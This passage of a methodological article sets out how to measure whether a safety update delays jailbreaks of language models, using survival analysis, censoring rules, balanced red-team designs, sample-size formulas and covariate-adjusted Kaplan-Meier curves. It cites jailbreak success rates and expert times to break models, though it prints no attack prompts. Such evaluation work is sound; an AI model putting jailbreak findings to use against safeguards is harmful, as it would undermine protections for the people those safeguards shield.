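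Testing one version can also help a later version survive longer. Davies describes the Institute's work with OpenAI and Anthropic as finding attacks, reporting them and helping to fix them. If a report from a test of the old version leads the developer to block an attack on the new one, part of the new version's longer survival is due to that test. The researchers have to define whether this counts as part of the update, because an update without the testing might not have delayed the jailbreak at all.

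Carry-over also means that an update can have two quite different effects. For attackers who start with a working jailbreak for the old version, T(0) is a few minutes. If the update blocks that jailbreak, they have to search for another, and the delay may be many hours. For attackers who start with nothing, the search may take as long on one version as on the other. The Institute's two tests supply one half of each comparison:

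| Attack | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Already public | 10 minutes | Presumably none worked, since the expert had to develop a new one |
| Developed from scratch | Unknown | Over 7 hours |

The public attacks available to the expert may also have changed between the two tests. So the figures measure how long each system resisted an expert who could use whatever attacks were public at the time, not how much longer Model B would take to break than Model A for an expert starting from scratch.

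Old attacks can even rank two versions in the wrong order. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) ran an automated search for jailbreaks against four generations of Google's Gemma models, then replayed each collection of attacks on the other three. The collections built against Gemma 2 succeeded 19.0 percent of the time on Gemma 2, while a fresh search against Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7 percent of the time, the highest rate of the four generations. But the Gemma 2 collections succeeded at most 6.7 percent of the time on Gemma 3, so replaying them alone would have made Gemma 3 look like a large improvement.

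The replayed attacks had low success rates because the search kept whatever worked best on its own target, and such a collection would probably do worse on any other model, including one that was no safer. Attacks built against the later generations also did badly on Gemma 1, with success rates below 8 percent. Mitra ran only three searches per model, too few for any difference between two models to reach statistical significance, although all three searches against Gemma 3 did better than all three against Gemma 2. In a small audit, a larger judge model confirmed only 74 percent of the harmful labels.

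One well-chosen jailbreak carried over completely on DeepSeek, while the average attack on Gemma carried over only slightly, so a developer can't assume either result. Replaying old attacks takes little effort, but it shows only whether known attacks still work.

### Which covariates to adjust for

A covariate is a candidate for adjustment if its value was fixed before the attacker first encountered the version and it may affect both T and which version the case involved. Denz and colleagues restrict their comparison to such baseline covariates. The four that matter most for a safety update are request category, attacker skill, access type, and what the attacker knew at the start.

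The AI Security Institute gives expert times to a universal jailbreak that show how much some of these can matter.

| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Request category, same model | 10 minutes for non-biological misuse | 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Access | 20 minutes with open weights | 5 hours with closed weights |
| Provider, biological misuse only | 30 minutes | More than ten times as long on the Institute's chart |

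The gap between categories on a single model is thirtyfold, nearly as large as the gap between Model A and Model B. The Institute compared those two models only on biological misuse, so category can't explain the difference between them, but it would matter in a dataset that mixes categories. Provider is constant when one developer updates one model, but any analysis that pools updates from several companies must account for it.

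The attacker's skill also matters. The Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its expert to develop an attack like the one on Model B. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that real jailbreaking expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. What the attacker knows at the start is harder to record, but a study can note which jailbreaks were public that day and whether the attacker had worked on an earlier version.

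Access type can be part of the treatment. If all attackers could write the system message before the update, and the developer removed that option as part of the update, adjusting for access would remove some of the effect the study set out to measure. If the developer instead happened to invite more attackers with privileged access to test the new version, adjusting for access is right.

Talokar and colleagues give a good example of the practice. The reference case for their hazard ratios is English, with no added thinking budget for the model and no defence. The researchers set the language, thinking budget and defence before the attacker tries its first strategy, so none of these can be a response to how the attack went.

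Refusals that testers observe after the update belong to the other group, the features that the analysis should not adjust for. Franco reports that under the search attack, the success rate was 8.52 percent for Opus 4.8 and 5.02 percent for Fable 5, which is 41 percent lower. But Fable 5 left many more prompts without a reply. Among attempts that drew a reply, the rates were 10.13 and 9.74 percent, so conditioning on refusals removes most of the difference. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under this attack comes largely from declining to answer more often.

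That is a useful finding about how Fable 5's protections work. But the second pair of numbers would be a badly wrong estimate of a safety update's effect, because it leaves out refusals, which are what refusal training is meant to produce. In a constructed example, the old version answers 100 requests and gives harmful help on 20. The updated version refuses 50 of them, including 10 of the 20 that had received harmful help, and behaves as before on the rest. The update has halved the number of jailbreaks, from 20 to 10, but the rate among answered requests is still 20 percent, so the update appears to have had no effect. In real data, the requests that a stricter version still answers also differ from those it refuses, which can bias the comparison in either direction.

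Effort raises the same problem when attackers adjust it to what they meet. Some give up sooner on a version that keeps refusing, and others take it as a challenge. The Institute's expert spent ten minutes on Model A because the attack worked after ten minutes. Comparing the two systems "at equal effort" by keeping only tests that lasted at least an hour would throw out the Model A test altogether, for the very reason that makes it informative. What a study can safely adjust for is the budget that each attacker had before starting. (When time itself is counted in attempts or hours of work, the effort already spent is the clock, and the question of adjusting for it doesn't arise.)

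### One update or updates in general

A study that gets all of this right can support the claim that one updated version resists jailbreaks longer than the old one, for a specified population of requests and attackers. Testing a thousand requests makes that estimate more precise, but the results still concern a single update. Showing that updates of this kind delay jailbreaks in general requires evidence from many pairs of versions, because the effect may vary from one update to the next.

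The available comparisons suggest that robustness does vary between versions. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on four Llama and eight GPT models and found that they generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within a model family. This is the best evidence here that robustness tends to improve. However, all 11 methods were published, so developers of the later models may have trained against some of them. New attacks gave less consistent results. In Franco's data, robustness improved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 and then got worse, though the doubt about the attacker applies to this result. In Mitra's data, robustness worsened from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 and recovered in Gemma 4.

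Even a clear change between generations is weak evidence about the effect of refusal training. Gemma 3 was the first of its family to handle images as well as text, and Mitra suspects that the redesign disrupted earlier safety training. But Gemma 3 may also have had different training data or a different training method, or its greater capability may have made the attack more effective. Mitra can't separate these explanations without details that Google has not released.

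Comparing only two versions can hide such reversals. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) examines the gap between how often models write working code and how often that code is secure. For Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, the gap is narrower in the newest version than in the first, but it widened in between.

Adding versions helps only if the test stays the same. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses by 7.57 percentage points on average, compared with 19.8 points for text systems in the benchmark's previous release. The benchmark's developers warn against treating the drop as progress, because the models, prompts, attacks and judges all changed between the two releases.

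## Designing the red-team test before it is run

A developer about to ship an update still has both versions, so it can prevent many of these problems instead of trying to correct for them later.

In the cleanest comparison, the developer makes two copies of one base model, gives one copy the extra refusal training, and uses identical filters, system messages and sampling settings for both. This rules out new filters or a different company as the reason one copy outlasts the other, though either might explain why Model B outlasted Model A.

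Both copies should face the same requests, so that neither looks stronger because it drew the harder ones. An automated attacker that keeps no memory between runs can simply try every request on both. People remember what worked, so each person should meet a given request only once. Four attackers and two sets of requests are enough for a balanced plan:

| | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
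| Attacker 1 | Set A on the old version | Set B on the updated version |
| Attacker 2 | Set A on the updated version | Set B on the old version |
| Attacker 3 | Set B on the old version | Set A on the updated version |
| Attacker 4 | Set B on the updated version | Set A on the old version |

Each set meets each version once in each session. The developer should assign attackers to rows at random, because a manager might otherwise send the best people to the new version first. A larger test repeats the pattern with more attackers.

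The order in which attackers try the two versions matters because they learn. In a hypothetical example, a fresh attacker needs six hours to break the old version and eight to break the updated one, and practice on either saves three hours on the other. If everyone attacks the old version first, the times are six hours and five, and the update seems to have made the model easier to break. If half the attackers start with each version, the averages are 4.5 and 6.5 hours, which recovers the true delay of two hours. Balancing the order fails if practice on one version helps more than practice on the other. If practice on the updated version saved only one hour on the old one, the averages would be 5.5 and 6.5 hours. The first sessions alone would still show the two-hour difference because nobody had practised yet.

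Attackers also shouldn't know which version they have, because someone who expects the new one to be hard to break may give up early or try harder. Hiding the version may not work if the update changes how the model words its refusals. The developer can check by asking attackers afterwards to guess which version they had. The people who confirm suspected jailbreaks shouldn't know the version either.

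Giving each version the same attack budget keeps one from looking safer only because attackers tried less. Matching hours or attempts alone may not make budgets equal. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that unfold over a conversation, points out that extra turns and retries let an attacker recover from refusals and abandon unpromising paths. Its restricted setting therefore allows ten interactions in total, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Some attack methods depended on a larger budget much more than others.

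The random split between versions need not be even. *Adaptive Experimentation for Censored Survival Outcomes* (Wang, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) derives the split that gives the most precise estimate of Δ(t), measured by the variance summed over all times. A version gets more cases if its curve is harder to estimate, for example because of heavy censoring. If the variance for some kind of request is four times as large on one version as on the other, that version should get two thirds of those requests. Nobody knows the variances in advance, so the method begins with a fixed split, such as an even one, and updates it as results arrive. In numerical experiments, the method was more precise than an even split, but an even split is easier to run and explain.

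### When only public releases are available

Outside testers usually can't get the base model without the update. But while the developer still offers both the old and new releases, testers can randomly assign requests and attackers to one or the other during the same weeks. This estimates the effect of the whole new release, including any new filters and changes in capability.

If the old release is about to become unavailable, testers should run the full test on it first and keep a copy of the automated attacker to use on its successor. Franco's comparison of Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 did not use the same attacker on both, because the attacker model had changed in between.

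A human team's skill can change between rounds, and the team can check for this by attacking the same unchanged reference model in both, such as an open-weight model on its own machines. If the team's median time to a first jailbreak on the reference model falls from six hours to four, the attackers have probably improved, and a similar fall from the old release to the new one is only weak evidence that the new one is less safe. The check is rough because a new technique may work on one model and not on another. If nobody tested the old release while it was available, the comparison has to rely on old records and covariate adjustment.

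### When to stop working on a request

The simplest rule is to end each run at its first success or at a fixed maximum number of queries, as *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) describes for automated attacks that keep revising a prompt. The censoring is then harmless, as in Topol's test, because the limit doesn't depend on how the model has answered.

The limit on attempts can also vary with features that testers know beforehand. *Conformalized Survival Analysis* (Candès, Lei and Ren, 2021) gives the example of a trial at several hospitals where the length of follow-up depends only on the hospital. Censoring is then independent of survival among patients at the same hospital. Similarly, a red team could allow 50 attempts for biological requests and 10 for others, as long as the analysis accounts for the category.

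Dropping requests because they look hopeless can make the Kaplan-Meier estimate of the share still unbroken too low. In a constructed example, 100 requests are unbroken after five attempts. Forty look promising, and 20 of these would break by attempt 10. The other 60 look hopeless, but six of them would also break. If testers continued with all 100, 74 percent would still be unbroken at attempt 10. If they drop the 60 after attempt five, 20 of the remaining 40 break, and the Kaplan-Meier estimate for the original 100 is 50 percent.

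This mistake can hide the benefit of a good update. When the new version refuses more, more requests look hopeless and testers drop more of them, which lowers its survival curve by more than the old version's.

Testers can save the same kind of effort without biasing the result by choosing at random which hopeless-looking requests to continue. Suppose they decide in advance to give each request they judge hopeless a one-in-three chance of continuing. About 20 of the 60 continue, and about two of those break. Each of the 20 represents three requests, so the two breaks count as six. Adding the 20 breaks from the promising group makes 26 out of 100, which gives the correct 74 percent unbroken. The testers' judgement can be subjective, because it doesn't determine which of the hopeless-looking requests continue. But they have to record the probability so that they can weight the results. If the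 40 promising requests and the 20 continued ones each counted once, 22 breaks out of 60 would give 63 percent unbroken.

The test as a whole needs a stopping rule too. A team that checks the curves every evening and stops as soon as the update seems to work will too often find an effect that doesn't exist. To avoid this, the team can decide in advance when to stop or use a method designed for repeated looks, such as the confidence sequences that Wang and colleagues provide.

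### Spending a budget that is too small

Finding rare failures may take thousands of responses per prompt, more than testers can generate for every prompt. Davidov and colleagues therefore choose at random which prompts to test at length. They count T in responses and compute a lower bound L for each new prompt, such that T is at least L for a target share of prompts, say 90 percent.

The researchers first train a model to predict from a prompt how soon an unsafe response might come. Because its predictions may be poor, they check them on a separate set of calibration prompts. For each of these, the model predicts f, the number of responses by which an unsafe one would have appeared with, say, 20 percent probability, up to a cap. The researchers then decide at random whether to test the prompt by generating f responses or to generate none. Finally, they choose the highest lower bounds on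 the number of responses before an unsafe one that fail for no more than 10 percent of the calibration prompts, after weighting each tested prompt by 1/π, where π is its probability of being tested.

Large weights make this check unreliable, so the researchers choose the probabilities to keep the average weight as low as the total budget B allows:

minimise Σ 1/πᵢ subject to Σ πᵢfᵢ ≤ B

The solution makes πᵢ proportional to 1/√fᵢ, except where that would exceed 1. A prompt that needs 400 responses therefore has half the chance of one that needs 100. The researchers set all of this after reading the prompts but before seeing any responses. If they adjusted a prompt's limit as its responses came in, C would depend on T and the guarantee would no longer hold.

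The guarantee holds for any language model and however bad the predictions are, but it includes a margin of error. With confidence 1 − δ, the share of prompts for which the bound is right is at least

0.90 − √((2γ² + 5)/n × log(1/δ))

where n is the number of calibration prompts and γ is the largest weight. For 20,000 prompts and 95 percent confidence, this comes to 87 percent if every prompt was certain to be tested, but only 72 percent if some had a one-in-ten chance.

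Davidov and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on sentence openings for Llama 3.2 1B to complete, generating about 30 million responses. An automated classifier labelled each response as toxic or safe. On the real prompts, the share of bounds that held was close to the 90 percent target for every budget they tried. The uncorrected predictions were too cautious, and a simpler random allocation gave invalid bounds when the budget was small. The guarantee holds on average over prompts, so a developer can't pick out the prompts with the highest bounds and expect 90 percent of those bounds to hold.

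A tester who attacks over many turns learns something from each reply and will want to use it. *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (Feldman and Romano, 2026) addresses this kind of dynamic budget allocation with a method called DAPRO. A follow-up, *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026), shows how a budget can adapt during a study without invalidating the statistics.

In the follow-up, tasks for an AI agent arrive one at a time. The method predicts an upper bound on the number of steps the agent will need, then sets a probability of running the task up to that bound. That probability can depend on the task and on all earlier results, but never falls below a fixed minimum. The method uses a fresh random draw to decide, so among tasks with the same recorded history, stopping doesn't depend on when the agent would have succeeded. The analysis then weights the observed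 results by the inverse of the probability. In one experiment with 1,000 document searches and an average allowance of 25 steps per search, the bounds held at close to the target rate of 90 percent. A simpler weighted method gave bounds that were needlessly high.

These were ordinary tasks, and the event was success, though Maor Lotan and colleagues note that it could also be an unsafe action. A red team can use the same principle within a conversation. After each turn, it sets a probability of continuing based on the replies so far, makes a random draw to decide whether to continue, and records the probability.

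None of these methods estimates the effect of an update. The bounds of Davidov and colleagues describe one version at a time, and they rose when the researchers increased the calibration budget, so a higher bound after an update might only reflect a larger budget. The stopping rule, however, does carry over to a comparison of versions.

### How many jailbreaks the test needs

The precision of the comparison depends mainly on the number of jailbreaks, because an unbroken request adds less information than a broken one. The statistician David Schoenfeld published a formula in 1983 for the number that a log-rank test needs. For equal groups, Oncostat's *Sample Size computation methods for survival endpoints* gives it as:

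d = 4 × (z₁ + z₂)² / (log HR)²

HR is the hazard ratio, the hazard on the updated version divided by the hazard on the old one. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it exists, z₂ is 0.84. If the update halves the hazard:

d = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (log 0.5)² = 4 × 7.84 / 0.48 ≈ 65.3

The test therefore needs about 66 jailbreaks across both versions. If 10 percent of requests lead to a jailbreak, it needs about 660 requests, or 330 on each version. That 10 percent is the average of about 13 percent on the old version and 7 percent on the updated one. If the old version's rate is instead 10 percent, the updated version's would be about 5 percent, and the test would need around 870 requests.

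Smaller effects take much more data to detect. Detecting a hazard reduction of a quarter instead of a half requires 380 jailbreaks, or 3,800 requests if 10 percent of them still break. A larger budget per request reduces the number of requests needed, because more of them break before the limit, but not the number of jailbreaks.

The calculation assumes that requests are independent, so four wordings of one behaviour shouldn't count as four requests. The *power logrank* command in the statistical software Stata has a separate calculation for randomised designs with clusters.

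Like the Cox model, the formula assumes proportional hazards, meaning that the hazard ratio stays constant over time. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), which studied how long language models go before contradicting themselves in a conversation, found that the risk changed over time and that survival models assuming proportional hazards had limitations. The risk can change over time without violating the assumption, as long as it changes in the same proportion for both versions.

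That condition can fail even when an update halves the hazard of every request. In a constructed example, half the requests are easy, with a 40 percent chance of breaking per attempt on the old version, and half are hard, with a 2 percent chance. The update lowers these chances to 20 and 1 percent. At the first attempt, the overall hazard is 21 percent on the old version and 10.5 percent on the updated one. By the sixth, it is 5.0 percent on the old version and 5.9 percent on the updated one, because most of the easy requests have broken on the old version while many survive on the updated one. A team that expects such a mixture should simulate its planned test with hazards from a small pilot instead of relying on 66.

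### The log to keep

Much of the later analysis is impossible if the team has to reconstruct these entries from memory. The examples are invented.

| Entry | Example | Why the analysis needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Start time and version | 3 March, 09:10, build 14 | Shows which filters and public attacks existed at the time |
| Budget | 50 attempts, three retries per turn | Gives the limit that applied before the outcome was known |
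| Attacker | Team 3, or the automated attacker's exact release and settings | Allows comparison at equal skill |
| Prior knowledge | Two days on the old version, one working jailbreak | Separates reused attacks from new ones |
| Reason for stopping | Budget spent | Shows whether the censoring was harmless |

The log needs to include the budget for broken cases too, because some methods, including that of Candès and colleagues, use the censoring time of every case. If the stopping point was random, the log should also include the probability of stopping there. An entry of "gave up" needs a reason, such as the end of a shift, a tester losing hope or the developer withdrawing the version. Automated attackers are language models too and sometimes refuse to write an attack, so the log should record refusals separately. Recording a refusal as a failed attempt makes the version seem to have resisted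 an attack it never received.

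## Computing the covariate-adjusted counterfactual curve

With a complete log, an analyst can estimate how each version would have done against the same mix of requests and attackers. The analyst estimates a survival curve for each kind of case, then averages the curves in the proportions of that mix. The economist Jiun-Hua Su combined these two steps in *Counterfactual Inference in Duration Models with Random Censoring* and called the result a counterfactual Kaplan-Meier estimator. Su's example is how the time people spend unemployed would change if a government cut the share of lost wages that benefits replace.

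No published study appears to have used this estimator, or any other covariate-adjusted counterfactual curve, to evaluate a safety update. Talokar and colleagues do estimate Kaplan-Meier curves for jailbreaks, but they compare defences by a graded harm score. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) follows AI agents for up to 20 steps, or until they take an action that ends the episode, and compares models and experimental conditions with Kaplan-Meier curves. *Time-To-Inconsistency* fits Cox models and two other families of survival model to conversations, but neither paper evaluates an update. Using Su's estimator to evaluate one therefore means adapting a method that nobody has tried on jailbreak data.

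### A survival curve for each kind of case

When the covariates take only a few values, the analyst first sorts the requests by category and draws a Kaplan-Meier curve for each. A covariate such as the attacker's years of experience is harder to handle, because a log may contain only one or two people with exactly four years. In 1981 the statistician Rudolf Beran proposed including the other attackers but giving them less weight the further their experience is from four years.

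To estimate the curve at a covariate value x, Beran's method gives each case j a weight:

wⱼ(x) = K((x − Xⱼ)/h) / (sum of K((x − Xᵢ)/h) over all cases i)

K is the kernel, a function that is usually largest at zero and shrinks with distance. The bandwidth h determines how far away a case can be and still count as similar. The curve is the Kaplan-Meier product with weights in place of counts:

S(t | x) = product of (1 − d(s | x)/r(s | x)) over every time s ≤ t at which a jailbreak occurred

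Here d(s | x) is the total weight of the cases that broke at time s, and r(s | x) is the total weight of those still unbroken and under test just before s. *KESurv* (Goswami, 2026) gives the formula in this form, which allows several cases to break at the same time, as happens very often when time is a count of attempts.

In a constructed example, five attackers each had one session on the same version, and we want the curve for someone with four years of experience. The bandwidth is also four years, and the kernel falls linearly from 1 when an attacker's experience matches the target to 0 when it differs by four years. The table shows the weights before dividing by their sum, because the sum cancels out of d/r.

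| Attacker's experience | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.5 | Stopped at hour 10, still unbroken |
| 4 years | 1 | Broke the model at hour 5 |
| 4 years | 1 | Stopped at hour 8, still unbroken |
| 6 years | 0.5 | Broke the model at hour 3 |
| 10 years | 0 | Broke the model at hour 1 |

The ten-year veteran's success at hour 1 has no weight, so the curve stays at 1. At hour 3, a session with weight 0.5 succeeds, out of a total weight of 3, and the curve falls to 0.833. At hour 5, a session with weight 1 succeeds, out of the remaining 2.5, and the curve falls to 0.833 × 0.6 = 0.50. An ordinary Kaplan-Meier curve for all five sessions would be at 0.40 by then, because it gives the veteran the same weight as everyone else.

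The estimate depends on the bandwidth. Doubling it to eight years gives the veteran some weight and lowers the estimate to 0.47. As the bandwidth grows further, the weights become equal and the estimate approaches 0.40, since Beran's estimator with equal weights is the Kaplan-Meier estimator. With a bandwidth of two years or less, only the two four-year attackers get any weight. The estimate is 0.50 again, but it is based on one break in two sessions, and a different outcome in either session would have made it 0 or 1.

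A narrow bandwidth therefore makes the curve noisy, and a wide one pulls it towards the overall average. *Rank-Based Estimation of U-Shaped Biomarker Risk Curves and Critical Points* (2026), which uses a similar estimator for medical risk, reports that the shape of the kernel has little effect and the bandwidth matters most. *Conditional copula graphic estimator for semi-competing risks data* (2026) chooses the bandwidth with an automatic rule. A team judging its own update should adopt such a rule before comparing the versions. Otherwise it could try several bandwidths and keep the one that made the update look best.

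Beran also suggested fixing the number of neighbours instead of the distance. The analyst then draws an ordinary Kaplan-Meier curve from the k cases most similar to x (*An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes*, 2024). If the covariate is categorical, so that two cases either match or don't, Beran's formula reduces to a separate Kaplan-Meier curve for each category (*Gone with the Record*, 2022).

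Similarity is harder to define with many covariates. Goswami notes that neighbourhoods become sparse and distances less informative, which makes the estimates unstable. Goswami therefore counts two patients as similar if enough other survival models predict similar curves for them. This might suit jailbreak requests, since two requests can share most of their wording but differ greatly in how hard it is to get them answered. But Goswami has tested the method only on four healthcare datasets.

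### Averaging over a target mix

The second step is simpler. Let X*₁ to X*ₙ be the covariate values of the n cases in the target mix. The counterfactual survival curve is the average of the curves at those values:

S*(t) = (1/n) × (sum of S(t | X*ᵢ) over the n target cases)

In the unemployment example, the curves come from people receiving the current benefits, and the target values are the benefits the same people would receive after the cut. Su compares the result with the ordinary Kaplan-Meier curve under current benefits.

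Four assumptions identify the two curves. The first is that the censoring time C is independent of T across all cases together, which Su needs only for the ordinary curve. The second is that C is independent of T among cases with the same covariates, which the curves at each value of x require. Neither assumption implies the other. In the earlier example, a red team allows more attempts for biological requests, which are also harder to break, so the first assumption can fail while the second holds.

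The third assumption is that unrecorded factors that affect T are unrelated to the covariates, both as they are and as they would be after the change. Suppose people with generous benefits also tend to be choosier about jobs, but the data don't include choosiness. Their long spells out of work are then partly due to choosiness, so cutting benefits would shorten the spells by less than we would estimate from the data. The fourth assumption, overlap, is that the target mix contains only covariate values that occur in the data.

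Su tested the estimator on artificial data with a known true curve. Each case had two covariates between 0 and 1, and the hypothetical policy pulled both slightly towards the middle of that range. About 23.45 percent of cases were censored. Su generated 1,000 datasets at each of four sample sizes and measured the mean integrated absolute error, which is the average area between the estimated curve and the true one.

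| Cases | Su's estimator | Kaplan-Meier, if the counterfactual data were available | Estimator that ignores censoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.148 | 0.144 | 0.341 |
| 200 | 0.109 | 0.105 | 0.339 |
| 400 | 0.076 | 0.073 | 0.339 |
| 800 | 0.055 | 0.052 | 0.341 |

Su measured the area over 3.9 units of time, so dividing by 3.9 gives the average error in the height of the curve. Su's estimator is off by about 3.8 percentage points with 100 cases and 1.4 with 800. The estimator that ignores censoring treats the time when observation stopped as the time of the event. More data cannot remove this bias, so the estimator is off by almost 9 points at every sample size.

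The middle column shows how well an ordinary Kaplan-Meier curve would do if someone could carry out the policy and observe the result. Su's estimator does nearly as well without that information. Its error halves whenever the sample quadruples, the usual rate for a simple average, even though each curve S(t | x) converges more slowly. Averaging over many values of x cancels much of the noise in the separate curves.

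These were favourable conditions, however. Censoring was unrelated to anything else, there were only two covariates, and the policy moved them very little. The bandwidth was wider than the whole range of each covariate, so nearly every case helped to estimate every curve. Su says the design isn't meant to resemble any real dataset. With more than one continuous covariate, the theory calls for kernels that give some distant cases negative weight, so it is sensible to use few of them. The simulation is strong evidence that an analyst must account for censoring, but a red team can't use it to predict how accurate its own curve will be with 100 requests.

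### From a changed mix to a changed model

Su's estimator can't evaluate a safety update in its original form. Su writes the time to the event as

T = φ(X, ε)

where ε stands for everything unrecorded and φ is the mechanism that turns a case's features into a time. The policy replaces X with X* and leaves φ alone. Applied to jailbreaks, this would answer a question such as how long the old version would have lasted if more of the requests had been biological. A safety update does the reverse. The requests and attackers can stay the same, but the model that they face changes, so there are two mechanisms:

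T(0) = φ₀(X, ε) and T(1) = φ₁(X, ε)

Tests of the old version provide information only about φ₀. The analyst therefore has to estimate the covariate-specific curves twice, once from each version's cases, and average both sets over the same mix. If p(x) is the share of the mix with covariates x, then

S₀*(t) = sum of p(x) × S₀(t | x)

S₁*(t) = sum of p(x) × S₁(t | x)

and the estimated effect of the update at time t is S₁*(t) − S₀*(t). Averaging covariate-specific curves over one common mix is called standardisation.

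Estimating separate curves has a precedent in medical statistics. *BENK* (Kirpichenko, Utkin and Konstantinov, 2022) applies Beran's estimator to treated and untreated patients separately and takes the difference between the two curves. Because the treated group is often small, it trains a neural network on the untreated patients to measure how similar patients are, then uses the same network for the treated ones. A developer with years of records on old versions and two weeks on the new one could do the same, but would have to check that requests that were about equally hard on the old version are still about equally hard on the new one, since a targeted update could change that.

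Treating the version as another covariate in the distance between cases would be a mistake, because tests of each version would then get some weight in the other version's curve. This would bring the two curves closer together and hide part of the effect.

The assumptions also change. Su's first assumption no longer applies, because neither curve is an ordinary Kaplan-Meier curve for all cases. The second must hold within each version, and overlap becomes positivity. The third is replaced by a weaker assumption, that there are no unmeasured common causes. For instance, if the most talented attackers prefer biological requests, this is not a problem as long as they do so equally on both versions. Su notes that the assumption can be relaxed in this way when a policy changes only some of the variables.

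Other assumptions about censoring may not suit a red-team test. *Nonparametric Tests for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity with Duration Outcomes* (2016) deals with a treatment that people either receive or don't, which is closer to a safety update than Su's problem is. It assumes that, given the treatment and the true time to the event, censoring doesn't depend on the covariates. A red team that sets different attempt limits for different categories would violate this assumption, because a biological request and a request from another category that would both break at attempt 20 would have different chances of being censored.

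### Forty requests on each version

A constructed example shows the whole calculation. A developer tests 40 requests on the old version and 40 different requests on the updated one, trying up to ten attack strategies on each request. Some requests are heavily defended, meaning they belong to the categories the developer guards most strictly, such as biological weapons. The others are lightly defended. The update mainly targeted the heavily defended categories, so the testers concentrated on them when testing the updated version.

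On the old version, 4 of the 10 heavily defended requests and 24 of the 30 lightly defended ones broke within ten strategies. The testers didn't stop early on any request, so S(10) is the share still unbroken, which is 0.60 for heavily defended requests and 0.20 for lightly defended ones.

On the updated version, 5 of the 30 heavily defended requests broke at strategy 2. The testers stopped work on another 5 after strategy 5, with no jailbreak. Of the 20 that remained, 4 broke at strategy 8. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is

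S(10) = (1 − 5/30) × (1 − 4/20) = 0.833 × 0.8 = 0.667

Of the 10 lightly defended requests, 6 broke at strategy 2 and 2 more at strategy 8:

S(10) = (1 − 6/10) × (1 − 2/4) = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20

An analyst who ignored the categories would draw one curve for all 40 requests on each version. This gives 12/40 = 0.30 for the old version. On the updated version, 11 of 40 requests broke at strategy 2 and 6 of the remaining 24 broke at strategy 8, which gives 0.725 × 0.75 = 0.544.

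| S(10) | Old version | Updated version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily defended | 0.600 (10 requests) | 0.667 (30 requests) | 0.067 |
| Lightly defended | 0.200 (30 requests) | 0.200 (10 requests) | 0 |
| All requests, unadjusted | 0.300 | 0.544 | 0.244 |
| Equal mix of the two kinds | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.033 |

In the unadjusted curves, the update appears to raise the chance of surviving ten strategies by 24 percentage points. But it made no difference for lightly defended requests and raised survival by less than 7 points for heavily defended ones. With an equal mix of the two, the difference is 3.3 points. Repeating the calculation at each strategy from 1 to 10 would give both adjusted curves.

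Su's formula would give a different result because its first step uses exp(−d/r) in place of 1 − d/r. The two are almost equal when each event involves a small share of the cases at risk, as in Su's setting, where time is continuous and no two events coincide. They differ a lot when six of ten requests break at the same strategy. Su's formula would put the survival of lightly defended requests on the updated version at 0.33, but the testers followed all 10 of these requests to a jailbreak or to the end, and 2 survived. When T counts attempts or strategies, the analyst should use the product form.

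### How precise the difference is

The usual measure of uncertainty for a Kaplan-Meier estimate is a formula that Major Greenwood published in 1926, and Talokar and colleagues use it for the intervals around their discovery curves:

Var S(t) ≈ S(t)² × (sum of dᵢ/(nᵢ(nᵢ − dᵢ)) over every jailbreak time tᵢ ≤ t)

The counts dᵢ and nᵢ are those of the Kaplan-Meier formula. For heavily defended requests on the updated version, this is

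0.667² × (5/(30 × 25) + 4/(20 × 16)) = 0.0085

For the other three groups, the testers didn't stop any request early, so the formula reduces to S(1 − S)/n. This gives 0.0240 for heavily defended requests and 0.0053 for lightly defended ones on the old version, and 0.0160 for lightly defended requests on the updated version.

Each group has a weight of one half in the equal mix, so each variance enters with a weight of one quarter:

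0.25 × (0.0240 + 0.0053 + 0.0085 + 0.0160) = 0.0135

The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.116. The 95 percent interval for the effect runs from −0.19 to 0.26, so the data are compatible with either substantial harm or a large benefit from the update. The unadjusted difference of 0.244 has a standard error of 0.110 and an interval from 0.03 to 0.46. An analyst who skipped the adjustment would therefore report a statistically significant benefit, most of which came from testing different requests.

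Nearly three quarters of the variance comes from the two groups of ten requests, because each makes up a quarter of its version's data but counts for half of the mix. More generally, in Su's theory, the influence of each case's error is proportional to how common its kind is in the target mix divided by how common it is in the data. If the testers had used 20 requests of each kind on both versions, the standard error would have fallen to about 0.10 and the unadjusted comparison would have been fair.

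A better balance would still not have given this test enough power. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.033, the developer would need about 95 times as many requests in the same proportions, or 7,600 in total. The calculation also treats requests as independent and the mix as fixed. If the developer estimated the mix from a sample of real traffic, the sampling error would add to the total uncertainty. If both versions faced the same requests, the errors in the two curves would be correlated, so the analyst could not simply add the variances.

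### How much of the gap comes from the mix

The unadjusted comparison combines the effect of the update with the effect of testing different requests. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Melly show how to separate two such effects in *Inference on Counterfactual Distributions* (2009), using the wage gap between men and women as their example. They calculate the distribution of wages that women would earn if employers paid them as they pay men with the same characteristics. This distribution differs from women's actual wages because employers pay men and women with the same characteristics differently, and from men's wages because the two groups have different characteristics.

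For jailbreaks, the corresponding figure is how the old version would have done against the requests that the updated version faced. Three quarters of those were heavily defended, so the old version's survival at strategy 10 would have been

0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.50

Averaging the updated version's own curves over the same requests gives 0.75 × 0.667 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.55. The gap between the versions, each with the mix that it actually faced, then splits exactly:

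0.55 − 0.30 = (0.50 − 0.30) + (0.55 − 0.50) = 0.20 + 0.05

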